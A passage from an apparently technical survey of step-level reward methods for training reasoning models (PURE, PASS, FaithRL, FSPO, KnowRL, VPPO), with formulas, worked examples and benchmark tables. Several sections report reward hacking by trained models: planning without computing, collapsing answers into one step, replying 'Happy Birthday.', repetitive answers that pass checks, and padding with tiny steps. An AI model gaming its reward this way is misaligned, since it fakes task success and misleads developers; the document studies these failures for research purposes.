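$$\hat A_{i,t} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j \;+\; g_{i,t} - \frac{1}{(G-1)N}\sum_{j \ne i}\sum_{l=1}^{N} g_{j,l}$$

The first baseline is the average reward of the group's other answers. The second is the average of their step-score returns over $N$ token positions, where $N$ is the 8,192-token length limit and positions after an answer ends count as zero. An 800-token answer fills only about a tenth of those positions, so this baseline is usually small and seldom changes the sign of a return.

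### What PURE gained

Cheng and colleagues scored steps with PURE-PRM-7B, a process reward model (PRM) they trained on the human labels of PRM800K. They used about 8,000 competition problems. For each update, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 problems and split the answers into steps at blank lines. They compared training on final-answer checks for all the problems, on the PRM alone, and on the PRM plus answer checks for a random tenth of the problems. The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. All runs with a PRM used PURE's minimum.

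| Starting model | Before training | Answer checks | PRM only | PRM and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum instead of the minimum collapsed at about update 25. By update 80 the average had fallen to around 30%, well below the untrained model's, and adding the answer checks did not prevent the collapse. Runs with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates. They also needed about 30% as many updates as training on answer checks to reach the same accuracy on 500 competition problems.

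The PRM alone did about as well as answer checks, even though it used no correct answers during this training. The combined method averaged 53.3%, but most of its lead over answer checks alone came from one benchmark of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead was only 0.6 points. The leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models are better evidence for combining the signals, since they depend less on that one benchmark.

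All these scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. That choice matters most for the PRM-only runs, because they got worse later in training. At about update 270 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in every PRM-only experiment.

The choice of PRM also affects how soon this happens. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE's training code and found that policies still quickly learned to exploit a PRM trained on human labels. When the PRM was trained on the same solutions without labels, policies exploited it less often and usually less severely.

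Evidence for the minimum also comes from medicine. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. A medical PRM scored each step, and the lowest score became the reward for the whole answer. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks from 63.5% to 74.0%, compared with 67.1% for rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. When they instead used the mean score, in which easy steps can dilute a bad one, the reward climbed to nearly its maximum of 1 while accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

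### Three ways models exploited the PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking in their runs, each with a different cause.

In the first, the model was asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven planning steps, with advice such as combining constants and applying known identities, but never calculated a number. As in the complex-number example, summing the scores caused this. Each planning step scored well and was also credited with the scores of all the good steps after it, while attempting a calculation risked a negative score. Using the minimum instead of the sum removed this incentive.

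The model also learned to exploit the reward by writing its entire answer as one step. This happened with an alternative baseline that subtracted, at every step, the average step score of the group's other answers. If that average is 0.1 and two answers each have a total score of 0.3, a one-step answer ends up with +0.2 and a ten-step answer with −0.7. The model therefore stopped writing blank lines, which left the PRM with a single block to score. In one such block, the model made a false assumption about a triangle's coordinates and gave the length of a median as √545 instead of 30. PURE's final formula avoids this per-step penalty by using a baseline over token positions.

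In the last exploit, the model avoided the question by replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or by writing nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening remark can score well even when it is the whole response. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, which favors responses with almost nothing to judge. Training with the PRM alone eventually ended in such responses. Answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that a generative judge might too. Fan and colleagues guard against a similar problem by giving no reward to any response without a readable final answer.

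### A collapse within five updates

Answer checks caused a different problem in a Qwen2.5-7B run that doubled the weight of the step scores. Up to update 360, some wrong answers were long and repetitive, but correct ones were not. At update 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive answers that still ended in the right result. The answer check marked them correct, so training reinforced the repetition. The run made one gradient step per update, and within five gradient steps, by update 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply.

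Cheng and colleagues conclude that these falsely positive samples caused the collapse, though their evidence is mainly the timing. They tried to test this by giving such answers a reward of 0, which did not help much. They say the model avoided the detector, which looked for exact repeats, by repeating itself in near-synonyms. That is plausible, but the remedy could also have failed because the model was already breaking down for another reason and repetition was the first symptom. Their PRM, which was not trained on this kind of text, did not stop it either.

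### Three faults that PASS corrects

Even with a better rule for combining step scores, training has to merge the result with the reward for the final answer and spread it over tokens. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies three faults in how GRPO-style training does this. Its method, PASS, corrects each one in a layer between the step signal and GRPO's clipped update.

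The first fault is pooled normalisation. Training often adds the step scores, the final-answer reward and sometimes a formatting reward, then standardises the total within the group, so the signal that varies most largely determines the advantages. Suppose four answers have final-answer rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and average step scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.80. Adding the two and standardising gives advantages of about +1.05, +0.95, −0.95 and −1.05, so the step scores barely matter. If the step scores were instead sums over many steps and ranged from 0 to 20, they would far outweigh the final-answer reward.

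PASS standardises each signal separately before combining them. This has a risk of its own. In the example, separate standardisation turns the step scores into +1, −1, +1 and −1, and adding them to the final-answer advantages gives +2, 0, 0 and −2. A difference of 0.05, which could easily be noise in the judge, now counts for as much as getting the answer right. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, also standardises separately but multiplies the process part by a coefficient $\alpha$:

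$$A_{i,t} = \hat A^{\text{out}}_i + \alpha \hat A^{\text{pr}}_{i,t}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the four advantages would be +1.3, +0.7, −0.7 and −1.3. Separate standardisation lets the developer set the weight of the step scores directly, but it does not determine what that weight should be.

The choice of which answers to standardise over may also matter. *PAPO* (2026) scores whole answers against a written rubric and standardises those scores only among the correct ones, so a wrong answer gets no credit for seeming well reasoned. It scored 51.3% on a set of olympiad-level problems, against 46.3% for its baseline. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) keeps the step scores of wrong answers but shifts them to average zero within each group. Generous scoring by the judge then gives wrong answers no overall benefit, but their better steps still rank above their worse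 ones. This method reached 74.9% on 500 competition problems, against 69.7% for training on final answers alone.

PASS also addresses a mismatch in granularity, since a step signal may cover more or less text than a single decision in the reasoning. A PRM gives one score to a paragraph that may contain several decisions. On-policy distillation compares the model's probabilities with a stronger model's at every token, so one decision can be spread over dozens of different values. PASS groups neighbouring stretches of text with similar values into chunks and gives every token in a chunk the same credit. If the signal is about 0.8 for 30 tokens and then about 0.1 for 20, the result is two chunks. The boundaries depend on the quality of the signal, so if a judge scores an error as highly as the correct reasoning before it, PASS will put both in one chunk.

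The third fault is that summing favours longer answers when step scores are typically positive and shorter ones when they are typically negative. If every step scores +0.2, ten steps total 2 and thirty steps total 6, so training favours long answers. If every step scores −0.2, the totals are −2 and −6, so training favours stopping early.

Subtracting the mean score does not reliably solve this. *PRPO* gives a condition under which training on step scores alone shortens answers, even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose the first 20 tokens have an average advantage of −0.1 and the next token has an advantage of +0.5. The first 20 advantages sum to −2, which outweighs the +0.5, so the model learns to stop before it reaches the good token.

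PASS divides the summed signal by length, which turns it into an average, so thirty steps at +0.2 are worth no more than ten. A model can still raise its average by adding easy material that scores above it, as the padded solutions of Gao and colleagues and the medical experiments of Fan and colleagues both show.

Wang and colleagues tested PASS with a PRM on mathematics and with a distillation signal on questions that require combining several facts. They tried two ways of standardising within a group, and PASS had higher first-attempt accuracy than GRPO in every setting.

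Current methods for agents still differ in how they merge final-answer and step rewards. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two before summing them without a discount, so its GRPO version pools the signals. *SWE-MILE* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, rejects step-level standardisation across runs because it introduces length bias, mixes the two signals and compares unrelated steps. It first computes an advantage from the final result alone by subtracting the average result of the other runs on the same task. This advantage always lies between −1 and 1, which gives a fixed scale for the step credit that SWE-MILE then adds as a correction.

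## Scaling the advantage of supported and unsupported steps

Advantage modulation multiplies an answer's advantage by a signal for each step instead of adding the signal to it. If the multiplier is never negative, the result of the whole answer determines whether training encourages or discourages a step, and the step's label affects only how strongly.

*Learning to Reason Faithfully through Step-Level Faithfulness Maximization* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called FaithRL, which withholds credit from unsupported steps in good answers and spares supported steps in bad ones from penalty. A step counts as faithful if the evidence supports it, whether or not the text shows how the model reached its answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) presents a different method, also called FaithRL. It gives PRM-based rewards to the sentences of correct answers, and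 when it detects an unfaithful sentence, it cuts the answer there and samples new endings.

### The evidence set and the verifier

FaithRL trains on multi-hop questions, which take several linked facts to answer. The training dataset, MuSiQue, breaks each question into smaller ones with known answers, and a 70-billion-parameter language model rewrites each question-answer pair as a statement. These statements form the evidence set $E$. For a question about the year in which the writer of the song "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, $E$ contains the statements that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991.

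For some questions, the documents lack one of the facts, so the right response is "I don't know", and $E$ gains an entry for that response. By the paper's definition, the missing fact also stays in $E$. If a model states that fact from memory, the step therefore counts as supported even though the final answer counts as wrong.

The same large model acts as the step judge. It reads the evidence set and one sentence of the reasoning, then outputs 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 if not. The judge's instructions are stricter than the formal test for a supported step, because they also require a 0 for plans, restatements and sentences without specific content. For example, "First, I need to find the songwriter" passes the formal test because it uses no facts, but the judge gives it a 0 because it is a plan.

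### The reward for answering and refusing

The outcome reward depends on how good the model was before training. If $x_0$ is the share of questions it answered correctly and $y_0$ the share it got wrong without refusing, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{correct answer, or justified refusal} \\ 0 & \text{refusal of an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{any other answer} \end{cases}$$

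Gui and colleagues call everything in the last group a hallucination, including near misses. For example, one test question is where Henri Christophe and other slaves held an uprising. With a key document removed, the GRPO-trained model answers "Haiti", which they count as a hallucination even though the remaining documents describe a Haitian slave rebellion.

A model that would be right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if $p\,y_0$ exceeds $(1-p)\,x_0$, which means

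$$p > \frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}$$

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 0.68 and 0.16 on the three test sets, which puts its threshold at 81%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.62 and 0.30, so its threshold is 67%. Under this reward, the model that was more reliable before training therefore has to be more certain.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. For every model, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. A two-level reward gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those. Wei and colleagues used the three-level reward to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with retrieved documents. Hallucinations fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-level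 reward gave higher accuracy, 60.3%, but left hallucinations at 39.5%. Raising the reward for a refusal from 0 to +0.5 cut hallucinations from 19.4% to 15.8% but raised the share of refusals from 24.0% to 33.7%.

The FaithRL reward comes from a metric called the truthful helpfulness score. If $C$ and $H$ are the trained model's rates of correct and hallucinated answers, the score is

$$\text{THS} = C - \frac{x_0}{y_0}\,H$$

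The expected reward is $y_0 C - x_0 H$, which is $y_0$ times this score, so Gui and colleagues can prove that raising one raises the other. Their proof concerns the expected reward, and the match is no longer exact when GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation.

### The modulation factor

Let $V$ be the judge's verdict on a step, 1 or 0, and $A$ the advantage of the whole answer. Each token of the step gets the factor

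$$M = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,V + \alpha & A > 0 \\ (1-\alpha)(1-V) + \alpha & A \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The formula has four cases:

| | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer above the group average | 1 (full reinforcement) | $\alpha$ (reduced reinforcement) |
| Answer below the group average | $\alpha$ (reduced penalty) | 1 (full penalty) |

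The main experiments use $\alpha = 0$, so a supported step gets $\max(A, 0)$ and an unsupported one gets $\min(A, 0)$. FaithRL therefore leaves an unsupported step unreinforced in an above-average answer and penalises it only in a below-average one. A shortcut that always leads to the right answer becomes rarer only if other continuations become more likely in its place. Supported steps in failed answers are not penalised, but they are not reinforced either, unlike in methods that reward correct prefixes.

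This example uses $x_0 = 0.68$, $y_0 = 0.16$ and four invented answers to the Freddie Mercury question. The rewards average −0.09, with a standard deviation of about 0.35.

| Reasoning and answer | Reward | Advantage | First step, scaled | Second step, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Mercury wrote the song. He died in 1991. *1991* | +0.16 | +0.72 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| B. Mercury wrote the song. Queen released an album in 1991. *1991* | +0.16 | +0.72 | +0.72 | 0 |
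| C. Mercury wrote the song. The documents give no date of death. *I don't know* | 0 | +0.26 | +0.26 | 0 |
| D. Mercury wrote the song. His tribute concert was in 1992. *1992* | −0.68 | −1.70 | 0 | −1.70 |

B is a lucky guess, and its irrelevant second sentence gets no credit. D is wrong only in its second sentence, which receives the whole penalty. C refuses a question the model could have answered, yet its advantage is positive because the one wrong answer lowers the group average below zero. With TruthRL's rewards, the same refusal would have an advantage of −0.30.

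Gui and colleagues define $M$ for tokens inside reasoning steps but give no factor for the tokens of the final answer. The choice of that factor matters for refusals. If the answer tokens keep a factor of 1, training reinforces C's "I don't know" at +0.26. If they have to pass the evidence check like any other step, training doesn't reinforce C's refusal.

### A hidden bonus for supported steps

All four answers open with the same sentence. GRPO's advantages on that sentence sum to zero, so apart from length effects, they neither raise nor lower its probability. This is correct because a sentence shared by every answer cannot explain why some succeeded. After scaling, the advantages sum to +1.70, so training reinforces the sentence.

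The reason is that a baseline averages out only if it does not depend on what the model wrote, and the factor does depend on it. Let $m$ be the group average of $\max(A, 0)$, which is about 0.43 in the example. Since advantages average to zero, the negative parts average $-m$. A step that has no effect on the outcome should get zero credit on average, but scaling gives it

$$(1-\alpha)\,m \ \text{ if supported, and } \ -(1-\alpha)\,m \ \text{ if not}$$

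The factor therefore also acts as an implicit step reward. It favours supported text whether or not the text helps, which is partly the purpose of FaithRL. It also discourages harmless planning sentences, because the judge marks them as unsupported. With $\alpha = 0$, training can lower the probability of a planning sentence but never directly raise it. Consistent with this, the FaithRL-trained model writes fewer steps, averaging 4.2 per answer on competition mathematics, compared with 6.4 for the GRPO-trained model.

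### What FaithRL gained

Gui and colleagues trained on MuSiQue and tested on three multi-hop datasets: MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. To create unanswerable questions for the last two, they removed documents containing needed facts, but never the document with the first fact in the chain. They then discarded any question that Qwen2.5-7B still solved in at least one of 32 attempts. Answerable and unanswerable questions count equally in the averages, and a justified refusal counts as correct.

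The table gives average results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. The last two columns are averages of the paper's separate scores for each dataset.

| Training | Correct | Hallucinated | THS | Correct, answerable | Correct, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 78.2 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with modulation only | 77.8 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 71.3 | 84.3 |
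| GRPO with the new reward only | 79.8 | 8.8 | 43.0 | 68.6 | 91.1 |
| TruthRL | 82.2 | 9.3 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 91.1 |
| FaithRL (both parts) | 82.4 | 7.3 | 51.8 | 70.7 | 94.1 |

Most of the fall in hallucinations comes from the new reward. Modulation alone lowers correctness by five points compared with GRPO. Adding it to the new reward raises correctness by 2.6 points and cuts hallucinations by 1.5, so modulation seems to need an outcome reward that already handles refusals well. That reward need not be the one derived from $x_0$ and $y_0$, which scores 43.0 without modulation, while TruthRL's simpler reward of +1, 0 and −1 scores 43.3. The paper doesn't test modulation with TruthRL's reward, which would show whether the more elaborate reward adds anything.

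FaithRL and GRPO get almost the same share of questions right, but FaithRL refuses about 21% of the answerable questions and GRPO about 5%. FaithRL makes up for this by doing better on the unanswerable questions, which are half of the test. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, FaithRL would get about 73% right and GRPO about 79%, with hallucination rates of about 8% and 16%. The better model depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

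For Qwen2.5-7B, the helpfulness score subtracts as much for one point of hallucination as it adds for 4.2 points of correctness, and FaithRL trains on almost exactly this trade-off. FaithRL beats TruthRL by 8.5 points on this score, but by 2.2 points on the measure Wei and colleagues use, correct answers minus hallucinated ones.

On Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL averaged 84.3% correct answers and 9.8% hallucinations, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% for GRPO and 81.2% and 13.1% for TruthRL. Its lead over TruthRL comes entirely from unanswerable questions, where it was right 91.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for TruthRL. On answerable questions, TruthRL gave more correct answers (78.8% against 77.0%) and fewer wrong ones (9.7% against 11.3%).

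During training on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO and TruthRL barely changed it. The step signal therefore strongly affects what the model writes, but the rise is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because the training rewards supported steps. The paper also reports that, of 39,876 MuSiQue answers, the number judged strictly faithful fell from 14,355 before training to 10,208 after it. That check compared the steps with the documents, not with the list of required facts, so the two measures can differ, but the fall is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in faithfulness.

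Results for different values of $\alpha$ support strong modulation, though not as neatly as Gui and colleagues suggest when they write that lower values consistently reduce hallucinations:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.4 | 81.1 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| Hallucinated | 7.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

Correctness improves fairly steadily as $\alpha$ falls. Hallucinations are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, but 0.25 is worse than 0.5 and 0.75.

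FaithRL also did better than GRPO on mathematics, which neither run had trained on. It solved 86.9% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, against 72.3% for GRPO, and 53.6% of the competition problems in MATH500, against 46.6%. Part of the gap may be due to GRPO training making the model worse at mathematics, which FaithRL avoided. The comparison omits the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, but other researchers measured it at 73.2% and 51.6% under their own test conditions. When steps were checked against the reference solutions, 74.1% of FaithRL's steps on GSM8K were supported, against 67.5% of GRPO's, and on MATH500 the shares were 52.3% and 45.2%. FaithRL's share on GSM8K was higher even though its answers contained fewer supported steps (3,584 against 3,867), because they also contained far fewer unsupported ones (1,254 against 1,861).

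Total arithmetic rose by 4.7%, and GPU time by 13.7%, from 99.6 to 113.2 hours. The increase was small because answers averaged only about 3.5 steps and the GRPO run already used the 70-billion-parameter judge to grade final answers. The relative increase would be larger for long reasoning, or for a project that grades answers with a simple program.

### How far the theory holds

FaithRL's stated goal is to maximise the share of answers that use exactly the facts in $E$. Gui and colleagues argue that this goal leads to sensible refusals, while two goals that may seem more obvious do not. A model rewarded only for correct answers never gains by refusing an answerable question, so it learns to guess. A model that only has to avoid hallucinations can refuse everything. The argument for their own goal is less complete. On an answerable question, a faithful answer earns the full reward and a refusal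 earns nothing, so this goal also discourages refusal. If the model cannot find the evidence, a guess and a refusal both earn nothing. The theorem states that the refusal rate will be stable, but the proof shows only that the goal does not favour guessing in such cases.

The goal also assumes that an answer that uses all of $E$ is correct, and that an answer with nothing from outside $E$ is never a hallucination. In the paper's test on MuSiQue with Qwen2.5-7B, the first assumption held for 72.9% of the answers that used all of $E$ before training and 91.2% after. The second held for 89.5% of the answers with nothing from outside $E$ before training and 96.1% after. Gui and colleagues average the figures from before and after training, which gives 82% for the first assumption, but at the start of training more than a quarter of the answers that used all the evidence were not correct.

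A further theorem about modulation states that with $\alpha = 0$, the expected update agrees strictly with the faithfulness goal, whereas ordinary training reinforces lucky guesses and punishes sound reasoning that slips at the end. The proof labels each whole answer as supported or unsupported, so lucky guesses and fully supported answers with wrong results both get a factor of 0 and drop out. The theorem explains the design but does not guarantee how the algorithm behaves, because the algorithm labels sentences, and many answers contain both supported and unsupported ones. Answer B in the example is a lucky guess, yet training still reinforces its first sentence at +0.72. The proof also uses raw rewards, in which C's refusal counts for zero, while GRPO gives it +0.26. Even under the proof's assumptions, the final gradient includes a separate penalty for hallucinated answers, so it is not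 the gradient of the faithfulness goal alone.

In practice, the need for annotated evidence is probably a greater limitation. Gui and colleagues assume that each question has one chain of reasoning, which fits datasets built that way. If a model finds a valid route through other facts, the judge will fail those steps, so they get no credit in a good answer and the full penalty in a bad one. Most training questions also have no annotated evidence. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) makes the related complaint that existing work on hallucination depends largely on external knowledge to detect errors.

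A step can also match the evidence without following from it. Gui and colleagues give an example answer in which they describe every step as a valid contribution. The question is which song on a greatest-hits album by the rapper Coolio samples Stevie Wonder. The document about the album mentions tracks from three earlier albums, one of them titled *Gangsta's Paradise*. The model mistakes this title for the song of the same name, concludes that the song is on the compilation, and gets the right answer. The GRPO-trained model refused to answer because the documents do not explicitly place the song on the compilation. A judge that checks whether a sentence's main claim is on the list of facts can pass the sentence even if the argument for the claim is faulty.

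### FSPO and KnowRL

Two earlier methods reward factual accuracy instead of use of the required evidence. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, a paper that later appeared as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, introduced FSPO. A verifier compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if they entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average score to the reward for the final answer and computes the GRPO advantage $A$ from the total. It then adjusts the advantage for each sentence:

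$$\hat A = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{entailed} \\ -|A| & \text{contradicted} \\ A & \text{neutral} \end{cases}$$

A true but irrelevant sentence, such as one about where Mercury was born, can therefore get full credit under FSPO, while FaithRL's judge would reject it. FSPO is more lenient towards planning sentences: it treats them as neutral, so they keep the answer's advantage.

For entailed and contradicted sentences, FSPO's rule is FaithRL's formula with $\alpha = -1$, while $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary GRPO. FaithRL lies midway between the two, so FSPO's hidden bonus for favoured steps is twice as large as FaithRL's. Because of the sign change, the worse a below-average answer is compared with its group, the more strongly FSPO reinforces the true sentences in it. With the advantages from the earlier example, the sentence "Mercury wrote the song" would get +0.72 in the correct answers and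 +1.70 in the wrong one.

Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 multi-hop questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy at telling correct answers from hallucinated ones rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on 500 competition problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. These gains are relative to the model before this training, so they include whatever ordinary GRPO would have gained on the same data. An ablation provides more useful evidence. FSPO outperformed both plain GRPO and GRPO with the average factuality score added to the reward, which suggests that applying the signal to individual sentences helps.

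*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks individual facts in the reasoning but gives no step-level credit. A language model splits the reasoning into single facts and checks each against a knowledge base. The share of supported facts, from 0 to 1, becomes part of one reward for the whole answer. The other parts are a format score of +1 or −1 and an answer score of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer. Every token then gets the same advantage, so training can still reinforce a false sentence in a mostly accurate answer.

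On 300 short factual questions, KnowRL cut a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose by the same amount, and correct answers stayed at about 1.7%. The ablations also suggest that the reward for refusing was the main cause. Training with only the format reward and the fact score left 80.7% of answers wrong, compared with 74.0% for the format reward alone. Training with rewards for format, correctness and refusing, but without the fact score, left 60.7% wrong. Adding the fact score lowered that by only three points, and on a similar Chinese test it raised wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%.

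Gui and colleagues ran FSPO and KnowRL on their own task. FSPO averaged 73.0% correct and 11.8% hallucinated on Llama-3.1-8B, and 66.0% and 18.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse than Qwen before training. KnowRL scored 78.7% correct and 17.7% hallucinated on Llama, and 75.8% and 20.1% on Qwen. Neither matched GRPO's correctness on either model. These results are evidence against rewarding facts regardless of their relevance, but Gui and colleagues tested both methods outside the conditions they were designed for, with half the questions unanswerable and parts of each method's configuration changed.

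### Multiplying and adding

Multiplying the advantage by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse its sign, so no step in a below-average answer gets positive credit, whatever score the judge gives it. Filler in a wrong answer therefore cannot produce a high return the way it did with summed PRM scores. A step score that is added instead can reverse the sign unless the developer keeps its weight small.

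However, scaling a zero advantage leaves it at zero, so FaithRL, like GRPO, learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. FSPO can learn from such a group because it adds the factuality score before computing the advantage, so two wrong answers with different scores can fall on opposite sides of the average.

Scaling also makes the penalty for a step depend on the other answers' rewards. In a group of eight answers, each with a reward of 1 or 0, an unsupported sentence gets −2.65 if its answer is the only wrong one and −0.38 if its answer is one of seven wrong ones. An added penalty could be the same in both cases.

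Few experiments compare the two approaches directly. In Li and Ng's ablation, adjusting individual sentences worked better than only adding an average score to the reward. Wei and colleagues tried adding a reward for reasoning quality to TruthRL and found that the simple three-level reward generally worked better than more complicated designs. Neither experiment compares adding a score for each step with applying a factor to each step under the same judge and outcome reward.

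## Keeping the correct part of a failed answer

Failed answers often begin with correct steps. Liu and colleagues, who developed VPPO, used a PRM to find the first wrong step in 3,000 randomly chosen failed answers from the early training of a 4-billion-parameter model. In 88% of the answers, at least one correct step came before the error, and the correct prefix averaged 34% of the steps. These figures depend on the PRM, which agreed with the reasoning model o1 about the position of the first error in only 60.3% of 300 answers. It placed the error earlier than o1 did in 25.0% and later in 9.3%, so the correct prefixes may be somewhat longer than measured.

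The team also tested whether these prefixes could lead to a solution. The model wrote 32 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME25, a 2025 competition exam, and then 32 continuations from the correct prefix of each failed answer. On eight problems, all 32 original answers failed but at least one continuation succeeded. On one problem, at least one original answer succeeded but every continuation failed. However, the continuations had more chances to succeed, up to 1,024 on a problem with 32 failed answers. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve the problem 3% of the time and 1,024 would solve it 64% of the time.

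Given the same number of attempts, a model isn't necessarily more likely to succeed when it continues from a correct prefix than when it starts from scratch. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 334 competition problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. With 32 new attempts per problem from each starting point, the model solved 40 problems from scratch and 31 from the correct prefix of a failed answer. The stronger reason to protect a correct prefix is that penalising it discourages valid reasoning.

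### How VPPO divides the credit

VPPO uses the PRM only on failed answers, and only to find the first error. The model numbers its steps, and the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues chose this threshold on 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers. The PRM located the first error exactly in 63.2% of them, too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and it found no error in the other 4.5%. Liu and colleagues consider only late detection harmful, because it rewards a wrong step. Early detection penalises some correct steps, but GRPO would have penalised them anyway.

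Let $P_i$ be the rewarded prefix of failed answer $i$, and $L_i$ the length of the whole answer in tokens. Before normalisation, each token gets

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer} \\ \alpha & \text{failed answer, token in } P_i \\ 0 & \text{failed answer, any other token} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward for a correct prefix, 0.5 in the main experiments. VPPO averages these values over each answer, which gives 1 for a correct answer and $\alpha |P_i|/L_i$ for a failed one. It then subtracts the group mean of these averages:

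$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_{i,t} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} \bar A_j$$

VPPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all answers fail with prefixes of similar length, their averages are almost equal, so the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it would produce huge advantages. An optional floor sets any negative advantage in a rewarded prefix to zero.

Suppose a group contains four 100-token answers, one correct and three failed, and each failed answer has a 34-token rewarded prefix. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each failed answer has an average reward of 0.17 per token, and the group mean is about 0.38.

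| Tokens | GRPO, mean only | VPPO, α = 0.5 | VPPO, α = 0.3 | VPPO, α = 0.3, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.75 | +0.62 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Correct prefix of a failed answer | −0.25 | +0.12 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Rest of a failed answer | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and prefixes of this length, the prefix's advantage is positive only on questions hard enough that fewer than about 40% of the answers are correct. On easier questions, VPPO without the floor still penalises the prefix, though less than the text after it. If all four answers fail, the prefixes get +0.33 and the text after them gets −0.17, so the model can learn from a group that gives GRPO no signal. FaithRL, by contrast, never reinforces a step in a below-average answer.

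### Why VPPO shortens the rewarded prefix

Rewarding the whole correct prefix taught the model to split its reasoning into many tiny steps. On one algebra question, it wrote 26 numbered steps, while a model trained with a shorter rewarded prefix wrote four.

The reward encourages the model to delay steps that might fail. Suppose the next real step leads to a correct answer with probability $p$ and is otherwise the first error. Its tokens then have an average return of $p$. If the model writes a harmless extra step first, that step is part of the rewarded prefix and earns $\alpha$ even when the answer fails, so its average return is $p + (1-p)\alpha$. With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the average return is 0.6 for the extra step and 0.2 for the real step.

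Liu and colleagues therefore leave the last part of the correct prefix unrewarded. A short extra step just before the error then earns nothing when the answer fails, although a long enough one would still earn some reward. They tested three ways of setting the length of the unrewarded part on the 4-billion-parameter base model. Average accuracy was 35.4% when it matched the question's length in tokens, 34.9% when it was 200 tokens, 34.5% when it was a tenth of the answer's length, and 34.4% when the whole prefix was rewarded. Matching the question's length has no theoretical basis, and the team compared the options on the same benchmarks it used for its main results.

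### What VPPO gained

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, in percent. This is Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without standard deviation | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 |

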